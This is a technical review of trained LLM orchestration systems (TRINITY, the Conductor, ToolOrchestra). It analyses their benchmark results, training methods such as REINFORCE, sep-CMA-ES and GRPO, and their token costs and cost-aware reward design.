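REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning method that samples choices and then makes those in successful runs more likely. Xu and colleagues attribute its failure to noise, since the reward is just a 0 or 1 per run and each trained parameter has only a tiny effect on it. After 60 iterations the method had learned almost nothing. It still picked workers almost uniformly, and it scored 26.6 percent on RLPR, below the 32 percent from random selection.

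A badly tuned REINFORCE run would give much the same result, and there's evidence that reinforcement learning can do better. Sun and colleagues successfully used REINFORCE to train singular-value multipliers, though in a simpler setting where one model answered alone and the method penalised drift from the original model. DeepLearning.AI's *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* reports that Sakana AI later trained Fugu-Ultra, part of its commercial coordinator, with another reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table shows little more than that evolution beat this version of REINFORCE at this budget.

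Xu and colleagues gave random search some help by setting its sampling range from the weights that evolution had already found, but it still tended to settle on a single worker or role.

The supervised coordinator came closest to TRINITY, but the comparison isn't exact. The supervised coordinator learned only which worker to call, with no roles, and Xu and colleagues trained its head while leaving Qwen3-0.6B unchanged. TRINITY without roles averaged 67.0 percent, only 0.9 points above the supervised coordinator. The roles and the singular-value multipliers may therefore explain most of the 4.2-point gap in the table.

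The supervised coordinator's labels were also poor. When several workers did equally well, Xu and colleagues picked one at random, a kind of arbitrary labeling that Shihab and colleagues advise against. On MMLU, GPT-5 got 16.4 percent of the labels and Qwen3-32B without reasoning got 16.3 percent, so there was little for the coordinator to learn. However, the label counts cover 175 LiveCodeBench questions, which is the size of the test set, whereas the training set has 400. If the coordinator trained on test questions, its score is too high.

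### The separability argument

Xu and colleagues attribute evolution's success to the structure of the problem. Their analysis assumes "block-ε-separability", meaning that the trained parameters fall into blocks and the effect of changing a parameter in one block depends very little on the parameters in the others. The ε bounds the remaining interaction between blocks. If this assumption holds, a diagonal method such as sep-CMA-ES fits well because it loses little by ignoring interactions.

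The analysis also assumes that the success rate changes almost linearly for small steps, that the algorithm's spreads stay roughly proportional to those that suit the problem, and that highly ranked moves keep producing progress at a similar rate. Under these conditions, the advantage over random search after T iterations grows roughly as T / ln(16T). At 60 iterations this expression equals 8.7, which must be multiplied by constants that the analysis does not specify.

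The evidence for separability is indirect. Xu and colleagues tried a head in which each of the ten scores depended on only its own tenth of the hidden state. It had 1,024 trained numbers instead of 10,240 and averaged 63.5 percent, against 70.3 for the full head. They took this as a sign of strong separability. But a head with two blocks and five times as many numbers did worse, at 59.7 percent. The ten-block head also always took the top-scoring option, while the other heads used softmax probabilities, so the comparison changes two things at once. The experiment also mostly tests whether part of the hidden state is enough to compute a score, not whether the trained numbers interact.

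The success of a separable algorithm also does not prove that a problem is separable. *A Computationally Efficient Limited Memory CMA-ES for Large Scale Optimization* (2014) notes that sep-CMA-ES beat the full algorithm on a standard test function with interacting variables, once the function had more than 100 variables. With that many variables, the full algorithm has too much to learn from a small number of trials.

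Another problem is that the second half of the analysis describes a faster phase that starts after about n iterations, or roughly 10,000, but training stopped at 60. The analysis assumes a learning rate of order 1/n for the spreads, so 60 iterations can hardly have changed them. In practice, the algorithm probably behaved much like a simpler evolution strategy with fixed relative spreads, which *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) describes as effective when a problem is separable and its variables have similar scales. The result seems to owe more to averaging the best of many noisy trials than to adapting each variable's spread, as sep-CMA-ES is designed to do.

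### Results with short answers

Xu and colleagues limited most of their tests to 4,096 output tokens per call, minimal reasoning, and five turns. In the rows below that name a single worker, that worker takes every turn, but the coordinator still assigns the roles.

| Version | Average | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRINITY | 70.44 | 61.46 | 88.00 | 91.56 | 40.72 |
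| No singular-value multipliers | 67.85 | 55.68 | 85.85 | 90.10 | 39.77 |
| No thinker | 68.69 | 57.80 | 86.20 | 92.75 | 38.00 |
| No roles | 67.02 | 58.28 | 82.00 | 91.64 | 36.15 |
| Last token | 64.66 | 50.85 | 87.00 | 82.19 | 38.60 |
| GPT-5 only | 65.95 | 59.54 | 75.66 | 90.74 | 37.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 62.99 | 46.51 | 83.05 | 79.41 | 43.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 only | 61.12 | 39.09 | 82.25 | 88.23 | 34.90 |

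TRINITY's average score is 4.5 points higher than GPT-5's. Its lead is 12 points on MATH500 but under 2 on LiveCodeBench, or about three questions in 175. On RLPR, Gemini alone scored 43.00 against TRINITY's 40.72, which contradicts the paper's statement that TRINITY outperforms every individual model on all four benchmarks. Roles mattered most on MATH500 and RLPR and made no difference on MMLU, where removing the thinker improved the score.

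Xu and colleagues chose the four benchmarks and the workers together. They searched for the combination in which picking the best worker for each benchmark would remove the largest share of the best single worker's errors. This is a sensible way to find a pool worth coordinating, but a 4.5-point gain is probably more than a developer should expect on an arbitrary mix of tasks.

Accuracy came at a price in tokens. These are the average output tokens per question:

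| System | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRINITY | 1,999 | 2,853 | 1,200 | 2,141 |
| GPT-5, one call | 1,113 | 218 | 66 | 220 |
| GPT-5, five rounds of self-reflection | 1,971 | 577 | 428 | 895 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 21,634 | 6,871 | 5,218 | 11,086 |

TRINITY uses fewer tokens than Mixture-of-Agents, a fixed scheme in which several models answer and another combines their answers. But it produced 1.8 times as many tokens as one call to GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, and 18 times as many on MMLU. These counts exclude input tokens, which also cost money and accumulate as each worker rereads the transcript. TRINITY's reward has no term for cost, so training did not encourage it to use fewer tokens.

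Xu and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by raising the single models' limit to 20,000 tokens, five times the default. This made little difference to GPT-5 because it ran with minimal reasoning. Its average output rose from 1,113 to 1,207 tokens on LiveCodeBench and barely changed on the other three benchmarks.

Voting made better use of extra calls on MMLU. The most common of five Gemini answers was right 91.57 percent of the time, level with TRINITY's 91.56. A vote among five GPT-5 answers scored 91.31 and, at 66 tokens per answer, would take about 330 tokens, roughly a quarter of TRINITY's output. This kind of vote only works when answers come from a short list, so it doesn't work for programming.

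TRINITY also matched or narrowly beat the best single model on four benchmarks it hadn't trained on. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, it scored 50.00 percent against 46.67 for Gemini and GPT-5, a difference of one question in 30. It tied with Claude at 35.80 on BigCodeBench, a programming test. It led Gemini by 76.82 to 75.25 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 9.60 to 9.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench. None of these margins is convincing by itself, but it is encouraging that the coordinator never fell behind the best worker, since the best worker varied from test to test.

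### Results at full length

On LiveCodeBench, the trained coordinator used only the three closed models. Xu and colleagues could therefore remove the output limit, which they had set because of the hardware needed to run the open-weight models. TRINITY then scored 86.2 percent without retraining, compared with 83.8 for GPT-5, 67.2 for Gemini and 46.5 for Claude. This was a record at the time, but Fugu-Ultra has since passed it.

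TRINITY's lead over GPT-5 is 2.4 points, or about four questions in 175, and it depends on the later turns. TRINITY scored 82.3 percent with a maximum of two turns, which is below GPT-5 alone, and 86.3 percent with a maximum of six. Xu and colleagues take the rise as evidence that TRINITY does more than pick a model, and that seems right. It is less clear whether TRINITY needs several models, because GPT-5, Gemini and Claude were each scored working alone. GPT-5 might have improved similarly with several unrestricted turns to check its own work.

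### A prompted model in the coordinator's place

Xu and colleagues also tried prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the workers and roles, without training it for the task. Gemini averaged 53.76 percent as coordinator, against 70.44 for TRINITY. (The paper's text gives Gemini's average as 64.14, but the four scores in its table average 53.76.) On LiveCodeBench, Gemini scored 26.28 percent as coordinator, compared with 46.51 when it took every turn itself.

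Xu and colleagues conclude that a coordinator can't infer the strengths of seven workers from a prompt but can learn them from results during training. This is plausible, since a prompt contains little information about how often each worker fails. But they tested one model from 2025, and today's models are much stronger. A prompt that included each worker's measured scores would also be a harder baseline to beat.

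### How fine-grained the routing is

TRINITY could be matching workers to individual questions, or recognising four kinds of task and usually choosing the same worker for each kind. Xu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the coordinator's hidden states to see what they contain. A linear classifier identified which of the four benchmarks a question came from with 100 percent accuracy, but predicted which worker the coordinator would choose with only 71 percent accuracy. A more flexible classifier reached 78 percent on worker choice.

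The 100 percent isn't surprising, because a programming problem looks nothing like a multiple-choice question. The lower figures measure how predictable the coordinator's choices are, not how good they are. They are also strangely low, given that the head is linear and works from the same hidden state. Even with the head's own scores as input, the classifiers predicted the worker only 78 to 79 percent of the time. If the coordinator always chose the worker with the highest score, those scores would be enough to predict every choice. Most likely, it samples from the softmax probabilities, so chance decides between workers with similar scores. If so, some of the variation in its choices within a benchmark is random.

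By a rough calculation from the ablation's single-worker scores, a rule that sent every LiveCodeBench and MMLU question to GPT-5 and every MATH500 and RLPR question to Gemini would average 69.08 percent. That would account for about 70 percent of TRINITY's lead over GPT-5 alone, leaving 1.4 points for everything else TRINITY does. The rule chooses workers in hindsight, from their test scores, but a developer could make much the same choices from training scores.

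The main exception is MATH500, where TRINITY scored 88.00 and the best single worker scored 83.05. Choosing one worker for the whole benchmark can't explain that gain. It could come from matching workers to individual questions or from having one model check another's work, but the published scores don't separate the two effects.

The released coordinator also looks coarse on everyday requests. *Porting Sakana AI's TRINITY Qwen-based model to Elixir/Bumblebee/Nx/Axon*, a forum thread about the port, reports a run over 37 short test prompts in which the coordinator chose Gemma 19 times, GPT-5 17 times and Claude once, and never used the other four workers. It sent a proof and a Python bug to GPT-5, and a security review, a customer-support letter and a sum to Gemma, the weakest of the seven on GPQA Diamond. For the sum, "What is 17 + 25?", it first called a verifier, before there was an answer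 to check. The run doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody collected the workers' answers and most of the prompts look little like the benchmark questions that TRINITY trained on. It does suggest that anyone who wants to use TRINITY for ordinary requests should train it on some first.

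## The Conductor, a model that writes the division of labour

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes its workers' instructions, whereas TRINITY could only pair a worker with one of three fixed roles. The Conductor is built from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model with about seven billion weights, and uses the same seven workers as TRINITY. It reads the question once and writes a complete workflow of up to five steps before any worker answers. The user receives the answer from the last step.

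### Three lists

After a few sentences of reasoning, the Conductor writes three lists of equal length. The first identifies the worker for each step by number. The second gives each worker a subtask in ordinary English. The third, the access list, sets whether each worker sees all of the earlier steps or none of them.

In one example from the paper, a user wants a program that counts the "complete" subarrays of an array. An array is a row of numbers, and a subarray is an unbroken stretch of it. A subarray is complete if it contains every distinct value in the whole row. The array 1, 2, 1 has three of them: the first two entries, the last two, and the whole row. The Conductor's plan has two steps:

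| Step | Worker | Subtask | Earlier steps the worker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Develop an efficient counting algorithm | None |
| 2 | 0 | Implement the previous worker's algorithm in Python | All |

The system sends worker 2 the user's question and the first subtask, and worker 2 replies with a method. The system then sends worker 0 the second subtask, with the first subtask and worker 2's reply included as earlier messages in the conversation. The system returns worker 0's code to the user. If the second access entry were empty, worker 0 would have to implement worker 2's method without receiving it.

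Other examples in the paper use 0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 for GPT-5, so here GPT-5 probably designs the algorithm and Gemini codes it. Nielsen and colleagues credit their best LiveCodeBench results to the reverse arrangement, with Gemini and Claude planning and GPT-5 writing the final code.

Empty access entries are useful when workers should not influence one another. In another example, the task is to find how much more Pam pays for five $20 tickets at 30 percent off than Susan pays for four at 25 percent off. One worker calculates Susan's total ($60), a second calculates Pam's ($70) without seeing the first result, and a third sees both and subtracts. The same structure lets two workers attempt one problem independently and a third compare their attempts.

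Nielsen and colleagues also tried a version that could choose individual earlier steps, such as the first and third but not the second. It averaged 71.4 percent over four benchmarks, against 72.4 for the all-or-nothing version, so they kept the simpler one.

### The reward and GRPO

A plan earns one of three rewards:

- 0 if the system can't read the three lists
- 0.5 if the workflow runs but its final answer is wrong
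- 1 if the final answer is right

The reward doesn't depend on cost or on the number of steps. The training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. For each question the Conductor writes a group of different plans, the system runs them all, and GRPO compares each plan's reward with the rest of its group. If Rᵢ is the reward of plan i, its advantage is

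Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four plans earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, so their differences from the mean are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. The squares of these differences average 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.354. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first plan more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two have no direct effect.

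GRPO also limits how far one batch of plans can move the model. Let ρᵢ be the probability of plan i under the current model divided by its probability when the system sampled it. Training tries to increase the average of

min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ) × Aᵢ)

where clip(ρᵢ) keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the successful plan in the example stops contributing once it is 20 percent more likely than when it was sampled, because the expression stays at 1.2 × 1.41 = 1.70 however much further ρ rises. The formula in the Conductor paper uses the letter r for both the reward and this ratio. Read literally, it would multiply each advantage by a fixed reward and leave nothing for training to adjust. *DeepSeekMath* writes the ratio out in full, with a separate one for each token.

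The 0.5 for a readable but wrong plan matters mainly early on, when some plans are still unreadable. Once every plan in a group is readable, only 0.5 and 1 remain, and GRPO treats them exactly like 0 and 1, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the strength of the update from such a group is

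√(k(G − k)) / G

where k of the G plans are right. This is 0.5 for an even split, about 0.12 if one plan in 64 is right, and zero if all the plans succeed or all fail. A question that the workers always solve therefore teaches the Conductor nothing.

With workers this strong, that is a real risk, and large groups reduce it. If plans for a question succeed 95 percent of the time, a group of eight has a 66 percent chance of containing no failures. For a group of 64, the size Nielsen and colleagues used, the chance is about 4 percent.

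Groups in which nearly all plans succeed or nearly all fail have a different problem. If 63 plans succeed and one fails, the failed plan gets an advantage of about −7.9, even if the plan was fine and a worker made a mistake. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces this to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are almost always or almost never solved, and proposes removing that step.

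### The training run

The training set had 960 problems from MATH (the source of MATH500), MMLU, RLPR and an early version of LiveCodeBench. Each of the 200 iterations used four questions with 64 plans per question, which makes 256 plans per iteration and 51,200 in total. The iterations covered at most 800 questions, so the Conductor did not complete one pass through the training set.

Training the Conductor took two H100 GPUs (Nvidia's data-centre chips), not counting the computing used by the worker models. The finished model's workflows average three steps. If its workflows during training were similar, the run took about 150,000 worker calls, close to the most that TRINITY's training could have taken. At the finished Conductor's average cost per question, those calls would cost about $1,200.

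The Conductor's prompt contains four worked examples of plans, and without them the average over the four training benchmarks dropped from 72.4 to 67.8 percent. The examples came from medical questions, advanced mathematics and a number puzzle, none of them in the training set. Using examples from the training benchmarks instead gave 70.4 percent. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that the model copies familiar examples instead of exploring. *COLLATOR* (2026), a later system that also learns to write workflows, depended even more on examples. It scored 48.5 percent on MMLU with reinforcement learning alone and 72.9 percent with only supervised training on examples.

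### Model choice and collaboration

Nielsen and colleagues tested the Conductor on the four kinds of task it had trained on and on three benchmarks it had not: AIME 2025, BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. In the unrestricted setting, where workers could use their full output and reasoning budgets, the Conductor averaged 77.27 percent, against 74.78 for GPT-5, the best single worker. For each single model, they used the highest score from their own runs and public leaderboards, which favoured the single models in the comparison.

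The table compares the Conductor with the best worker on each benchmark. The restricted setting limits each call to short outputs and minimal reasoning, the same limits used in most of TRINITY's tests. The averages in the restricted columns are calculated from the benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | Best worker, unrestricted | Conductor, unrestricted | Best worker, restricted | Conductor, restricted |
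|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 99.0 (GPT-5) | 99.4 | 85.3 (Gemini) | 89.3 |
| MMLU | 93.5 (GPT-5) | 94.1 | 91.5 (Gemini) | 93.1 |
| RLPR | 42.2 (GPT-5) | 44.8 | 39.6 (Gemini) | 42.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.9 (GPT-5) | 83.9 | 57.5 (GPT-5) | 64.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.8 (GPT-5) | 93.3 | 46.7 (GPT-5, Gemini) | 66.7 |
| BigCodeBench | 37.5 (Gemini) | 37.9 | 35.8 (Claude) | 37.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.8 (Gemini) | 87.5 | 75.3 (Gemini) | 81.3 |
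| Average | 75.8 | 77.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 |

A rule that used Gemini for BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond and GPT-5 for everything else would average about 75.8 percent in the unrestricted setting. That accounts for about one point of the Conductor's 2.5-point lead over GPT-5. The other roughly 1.4 points must come from either choosing different workers for different questions within a benchmark or having workers build on one another's output.

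These 1.4 points are an average of small margins. On MATH500, AIME and BigCodeBench, the Conductor leads the best worker by less than one question per run. On GPQA Diamond, it leads by about five questions out of 198.

The same calculation gives a much larger remainder in the restricted setting. Gemini, the best single worker there, averages 59.1 percent. Picking the best worker for each benchmark would raise that to 61.7, and the Conductor reaches 67.9, which is 6.2 points higher still. Nearly half of those 6.2 points come from AIME, where the Conductor solved 20 of the 30 problems and the best workers solved 14.

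This is probably partly because a workflow gives its workers several chances to write at length, which matters most when each call is short. GPT-5 alone, with its full reasoning budget, scored 90.8 percent on AIME, so the restricted Conductor recovered less than half of the points lost to the restriction. Nielsen and colleagues gave single models the same extra room as in TRINITY's tests. On the four training benchmarks, Gemini averaged 67.6 percent with the longer output limit and GPT-5 averaged 64.5 with self-reflection, against 72.4 for the Conductor, but both single models still ran with minimal reasoning.

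### The same workflows with one model

A more direct way to separate model choice from collaboration is to keep the workflows and remove the choice. Nielsen and colleagues did this by replacing every worker with GPT-5, in the unrestricted setting:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 90.8 | 32.8 | 82.3 | 68.6 |
| Conductor, every worker GPT-5 | 93.3 | 33.5 | 82.6 | 69.8 |
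| Best worker for each benchmark | 90.8 | 37.5 | 84.8 | 71.0 |
| Conductor, full pool | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 | 72.9 |

The source of the gain differs by benchmark. On AIME, GPT-5 following the Conductor's plans did as well as the full pool, so other companies' models added nothing. On BigCodeBench, nearly all the gain came from using a model other than GPT-5. GPQA Diamond provides the best evidence of real collaboration, because the full pool beat both GPT-5 with a workflow and Gemini alone. The natural next test would be a workflow using only Gemini, the stronger model on that benchmark, but the paper doesn't include one.

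A workflow can outperform its best worker by returning the workers' most common answer or by reaching an answer that none of them would have reached alone. The Conductor's GPQA gain could come from either process. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) examined workflows in which a final model combines the others' answers. When this model wrote only an answer, it returned the most common one. It solved questions that every worker had got wrong only when it wrote longer outputs.

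Nielsen and colleagues also tested how much the written subtasks matter. They retrained the Conductor to choose only the workers and access lists, and every worker was simply told to solve the user's question. In the restricted setting, its average over the four training benchmarks fell from 72.35 to 70.46 percent, practically the same as TRINITY's 70.44. Most of the loss was on LiveCodeBench, where the score fell from 64.3 to 58.6. On the other three benchmarks the loss was under one point. Programming problems have many constraints on format and running time, so a good instruction has more to specify.

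### What training added

GPT-5 and Gemini can also write workflows without training. Nielsen and colleagues gave each of them the Conductor's prompt and a pool of the three closed models, with unlimited retries whenever a plan was unreadable:

| Coordinator | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.4 | 93.3 | 33.1 | 86.4 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3 | 93.3 | 35.1 | 87.6 | 71.6 |
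| Conductor | 83.9 | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 | 75.6 |

Gemini matched the trained Conductor on AIME and GPQA Diamond, so the strongest evidence for collaboration doesn't depend on training. The Conductor's advantage comes almost entirely from the two programming benchmarks, and mostly from LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 would have scored 82.9 percent working alone. Training seems to have taught the Conductor to avoid workflows that make GPT-5's code worse, and to improve on GPT-5's solo score by about one point.

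Nielsen and colleagues attribute the untrained coordinators' poor results to wrong beliefs about which workers are good at what. A simpler explanation may be that the Conductor's prompt identifies workers only by number, to stop the model from relying on what it has read about well-known models. If GPT-5 and Gemini saw the same prompt, as the paper states, they could not know which number stood for the best programmer.

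### Four other coordinators and their costs

In the restricted setting, Nielsen and colleagues also compared the Conductor with four existing methods for combining the same seven workers.

*RouterDC* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls one worker per question. It uses a text encoder with fewer than 100 million weights to turn each question into a list of numbers. Each worker has its own list, and the router picks the worker whose list is most similar to the question's. Training moves a question's list towards those of the three workers that scored best on it and away from those of workers that did badly. This avoids arbitrarily labelling a single worker as the right choice for each question.

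MasRouter (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can call several workers per question. It learns to choose a form of collaboration, such as a chain or a debate, then the number of participants, their roles and a model for each. It picks all of these from preset menus, so it can't write a new subtask. Its training signal is success minus cost.

Smoothie chooses a model based on all the workers' answers, without using reference answers. Mixture-of-Agents makes eight calls here, seven to get the workers' answers and one to combine them.

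These are the averages over MATH500, MMLU, RLPR and LiveCodeBench:

| System | Score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterDC | 52.4% | 840 | $0.006 |
| MasRouter | 56.9% | 4,970 | $0.013 |
| Conductor | 72.4% | 1,820 | $0.024 |
| Smoothie | 56.5% | 9,909 | $0.039 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 62.1% | 11,203 | $0.049 |

Sakana AI's *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, the company's summary of the paper, states that the Conductor beats systems like Mixture-of-Agents "at a fraction of the cost", which is about half. The paper also states that every baseline except RouterDC has a strictly higher inference cost than the Conductor, but by its own figures MasRouter costs 44 percent less. The statement is true of tokens, since MasRouter used 2.7 times as many as the Conductor. But MasRouter's tokens cost about $2.70 per million and the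 Conductor's about $13, so MasRouter must have relied on much cheaper workers. This is to be expected, because MasRouter is trained on cost and the Conductor's reward ignores it.

The Conductor compares well with repeated calls to one strong model. On MMLU it scored 93.1 percent at 0.9 cents per question, while a vote among five GPT-5 answers scored 91.3 percent at about 1.4 cents. A single GPT-5 answer scored 89.8 percent and, at a fifth of the vote's price, would cost roughly a third as much as the Conductor. These prices are for short answers with minimal reasoning, and the unrestricted results would have cost more.

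All four baselines scored below Gemini alone, which averaged 64.1 percent, so the Conductor's eight-point lead over Gemini is stronger evidence of its quality than its ten-to-twenty-point lead over the baselines. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, RouterDC beat the best of seven small open-weight models by 2.8 points on familiar tasks. Here it had 500 training questions and a pool of models that differed much more in strength. Smoothie's simpler version, which picks one model for all questions, has exactly the same four scores as Qwen3-32B with reasoning, so it presumably chose that model over all three closed ones.

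### Weak workers in a mixture

Mixture-of-Agents scored 38.6 percent on LiveCodeBench, although one of its seven workers, GPT-5, scored 57.5 percent alone. After reading the logs, Nielsen and colleagues concluded that wrong answers from weaker workers often misled the model that combined them. In an MMLU question about good manners, for example, Gemini answered correctly, but the open-weight models' faulty reasoning led to a wrong final choice.

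This explanation is plausible, but Nielsen and colleagues picked the combining model for Mixture-of-Agents at random, which could also explain the loss. Four of the seven workers are open-weight models that scored between 7 and 31 percent on LiveCodeBench, so a weak model may often have written the final code. Always using GPT-5 for the last step would show how much of the loss came from misleading answers.

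The test with GPT-5 as an untrained coordinator provides better evidence. When GPT-5 could use all seven workers instead of only the three closed ones, its average over four benchmarks fell from 70.0 to 60.0 percent, and its AIME score from 93.3 to 76.7 percent. The coordinator and the prompt stayed the same, so the extra workers caused the drop. Nielsen and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 often gave the final check to the small DeepSeek model, which then returned the answer in the wrong format.

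Weak workers can still be useful for particular steps. On some BigCodeBench questions, GPT-5 broke the benchmark's strict formatting rules when it was the final checker, and the workflow succeeded once the Conductor gave that step to Qwen3-32B or the DeepSeek model.

### A smaller Conductor and other pools

Nielsen and colleagues trained a version with three billion weights in the same way. By the end of training, it called the three closed models in about the same proportions as the 7B version but did worse on LiveCodeBench. They attribute the difference to the quality of the subtasks. In one example, a user asked for the 2,002nd term of a sequence, with only the final result shown. The 3B model passed that restriction on to the first worker, so the workers meant to check the solution had no intermediate steps to check.

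That fits the earlier finding that written subtasks matter most on LiveCodeBench. It isn't conclusive, because two models can call the same workers equally often overall and still assign them to different questions or steps.

The original Conductor trained with the whole pool and rarely used the open-weight models. To make it more flexible, Nielsen and colleagues trained it further with a random subset of the workers available for each question. With only the open-weight models, this version scored almost 10 percent higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in the restricted setting. With only the closed models, it did as well as before. A user who can't send data to outside companies could therefore still benefit from coordination.

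Nielsen and colleagues describe this as adapting to arbitrary sets of workers, but the random subsets all came from the same seven models. The Conductor learned from rewards what the model behind each number in its prompt is good at, and it would have had no such training with a newly released model. The experiment doesn't show how much retraining a new worker would need.

### Revising the plan

The basic Conductor can't react if a step goes wrong, because it finishes planning before the first worker replies. In a recursive version, the system shows the Conductor the final response after the workflow ends and asks for another set of lists. If all three lists are empty, the response goes to the user unchanged. Otherwise, the lists start a new workflow, which can check or correct the first one. The operator sets the maximum number of rounds.

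Training the recursive version took 20 more iterations on 350 questions from LiveCodeBench and RLPR. In the restricted setting, the score on BigCodeBench rose from 37.8 to 40.0 percent, or about three questions in 148. GPQA Diamond rose from 81.3 to 82.3 percent (two questions), and AIME stayed at 66.7. On BigCodeBench, the second round used Claude and Gemini more and GPT-5 less, which is the right correction for that benchmark. The recursive version made less than twice as many worker calls as the original, but that is still a large increase for a gain of about one point on average.

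Tests on office work suggest that reacting to results can matter more when a task involves software tools. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) compared complete plans written in advance with step-by-step decisions on 650 business procedures, using one model at a time. Deciding step by step was more accurate for every model, but the gap shrank from 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 for Claude Opus 5. Across three models, the step-by-step method also needed 23 times as many model calls as planning in advance. Letting the models revise their complete plans after seeing them run raised accuracy by an average of 6.2 points.

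The gap probably overstates the Conductor's disadvantage, because the Conductor reads each question before planning, whereas Liu and colleagues' advance plans had to work for inputs the model hadn't seen. But benchmark questions give a plan few chances to fail partway through. On longer tasks, a later coordinator, *E³-Orch* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to adapt its plan as the work proceeds, and its reward includes the cost of execution.

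## ToolOrchestra and coordinators rewarded for spending less

The Conductor's reward does not include price, so its training did not favour a cheap worker over an equally capable expensive one. ToolOrchestra, a training method from the chip company NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, includes both cost and waiting time in the reward. Its coordinator slightly outscored GPT-5 on three benchmarks at about a third of the cost. Other attempts to include the price of calls in the reward have worked less well, partly because of how they combine price with success.

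### The price at which two workers tie

The simplest reward of this kind is

reward = success − k × cost

Success is 1 or 0, and k is the penalty per dollar, which does the same job as λ in a router's scoring rule. Suppose a cheap worker succeeds on 70 percent of tasks at $0.01 each, and a strong one on 80 percent at $0.11. Their average rewards are:

| k per dollar | Cheap worker | Strong worker | Better choice |
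|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.695 | 0.745 | Strong |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.690 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.580 | Cheap |

The strong worker raises the success rate by ten percentage points for an extra ten cents, so the two workers tie when k is 0.10 / $0.10 = 1 per dollar. Setting k at 1 means valuing a solved task at $1. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) expresses the same break-even point in dollars, as the difference in cost divided by the difference in success rate.

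A coordinator that can't tell tasks apart should send everything to the strong worker when k is below 1 and to the cheap worker when k is above 1. A coordinator that recognises hard tasks can do better. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with success rates of 94 percent for the cheap worker and 96 percent for the strong one, and half are hard, with rates of 46 and 64 percent. The averages are still 70 and 80 percent, but the workers tie at k = 0.2 on easy tasks and at k = 1.8 on hard ones. Between those values, the best policy sends easy tasks to the cheap worker and hard tasks to the strong one, solving 79 percent of tasks at an average of six cents. Below 0.2 it always calls the strong worker, and above 1.8 it always calls the cheap one. Sending everything to one worker can therefore be the correct response to a badly chosen k, in which case more training won't help.

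### How ToolOrchestra handles a task

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to coordinate other models and ordinary software tools. The resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, reasons about the task so far, calls a tool, reads the reply, and repeats this for up to 50 turns. In the main tests it could search the web or a local document collection, run code, and call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or several open-weight models, some specialized in mathematics or programming. Unlike the basic Conductor, it can react when a step goes wrong.

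Orchestrator-8B reads a short description of each model it can call. Su and colleagues produced these descriptions by running each model on ten training tasks and having another language model summarise its strengths and weaknesses. The description of Qwen3-32B, for example, lists biology as a strength and exact chemical names as a weakness.

The training data combined a public dataset, GeneralThought-430K, with a synthetic one called ToolScale, which has 4,063 tasks in ten domains such as travel, medicine and railways. For each domain, a language model generated a database, functions for using it, and tasks, each with a reference sequence of function calls. Su and colleagues discarded tasks whose reference calls caused errors, tasks that models failed to solve in eight attempts, and tasks that needed no action. An attempt at a ToolScale task succeeds only if it leaves the database in the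 right state, works on the right entries, and mentions the information the user needs.

### The four reward terms

For each task, Orchestrator-8B makes a group of attempts, and the system measures four things about each one:

- outcome: 1 if the attempt solved the task and 0 if not, with GPT-5 comparing answers where wording can vary
- money: minus the dollar cost of all input and output tokens
- time: minus the waiting time
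- tool use: how many times the attempt called each tool

The system then rescales every measurement within the group:

scaled value = (value − lowest in group) / (highest in group − lowest in group)

The cheapest attempt gets 1 for money and the most expensive gets 0. If all attempts have the same value, the scaled value is 0. Each user has a weight p between 0 and 1 for every term, and the reward for a correct attempt is

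R = p(outcome) × outcome + p(money) × money + p(time) × time + the sum of p(tool) × calls over all tools

with scaled values throughout. A wrong attempt gets 0, however cheap it was.

Suppose a user puts a weight of 1 on outcome, 0.5 on money and 0 on the rest. Three correct attempts cost $0.05, $0.15 and $0.25, and a fourth attempt fails. The rewards are 1.5, 1.25, 1 and 0. If every attempt had cost a hundredth as much, the rewards would not change. The penalty per dollar therefore changes from task to task, and saving a fraction of a cent can count as much as saving 20 cents.

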